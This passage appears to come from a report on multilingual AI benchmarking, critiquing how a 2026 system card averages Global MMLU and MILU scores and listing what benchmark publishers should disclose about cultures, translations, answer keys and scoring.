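Developers usually publish much less detail than this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, gives two multilingual results. On Global MMLU, the model averaged 94.0% across 42 languages in a single run. On MILU, it averaged 93.0% across ten Indian languages and English in five runs. MILU draws on regional and state exams in India, and the card describes it as a test of culturally grounded knowledge. The card doesn't give scores for individual languages or separate culturally sensitive questions from culturally agnostic ones.

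An average over 42 languages can hide a serious weakness. If a model scored 60% in one language and 94.8% in each of the others, its average would still be 94.0%. When Singh and colleagues tested older models, scores varied nearly twice as much among languages with few digital resources as among those with many. Such gaps are therefore most likely in languages whose speakers have the fewest alternatives.

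The average may also hide a difference between culturally sensitive and culturally agnostic questions. If 28% of the questions are sensitive, as in the annotated sample, a model could score 94% overall by getting 94% on both kinds, or by getting 98% on agnostic questions and 84% on sensitive ones. Singh and colleagues have published the labels for that sample, so a developer that has run the full test could report both scores without running the model again.

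Global MMLU also mixes human and machine translation. Professionals translated or edited the questions for 14 languages and volunteers contributed to another 11, while 16 have only machine translations. In Yoruba, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did significantly better on machine-translated questions than on human-translated ones, so an average over all the languages may overstate a model's performance.

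Only four of the 42 languages (English, Hindi, Bengali and Telugu) are also in MILU. For the other 38, the card's multilingual results come entirely from translated questions. Anthropic may have reported a broader native test earlier in the year. According to a comment in Hacker News' *System Card* thread, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, which came out in June, reported a score of 90.5% on INCLUDE, the collection of local exams in 44 languages. The September card's multilingual section has no INCLUDE score.

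Google also reports a single average per benchmark for Gemini 3, with 91.8% on a multilingual version of MMLU and 93.4% on *Global PIQA* (as transcribed by Kellogg, 2025). Including *Global PIQA* is an improvement, but developers should state whether a score refers to its native or its parallel set.

### What a published test should disclose

- **Cultures and classes:** which cultures the test covers, how many items each class has in each language, and who sorted them
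- **Origin:** who wrote the items, in which language, and how much of each translation a native speaker checked
- **Answer keys:** whose reading each key records, when the designer collected it, and how many informants agreed
- **Removed items:** how many items the designer dropped for each culture, why, and which models helped to filter them
- **Scores:** the result for each class and language, the chance level, and the weights behind any average
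- **Scoring rule:** whether credit goes to items or sets, and how many answers the scoring program could not read
- **Human scores:** how many people answered the same items, and how the designer recruited them
- **Uncertainty:** a margin for each score, the number of independent items or sets behind it, and the number of runs
- **Test conditions:** the exact version of each model, the date, and the language and wording of the instructions
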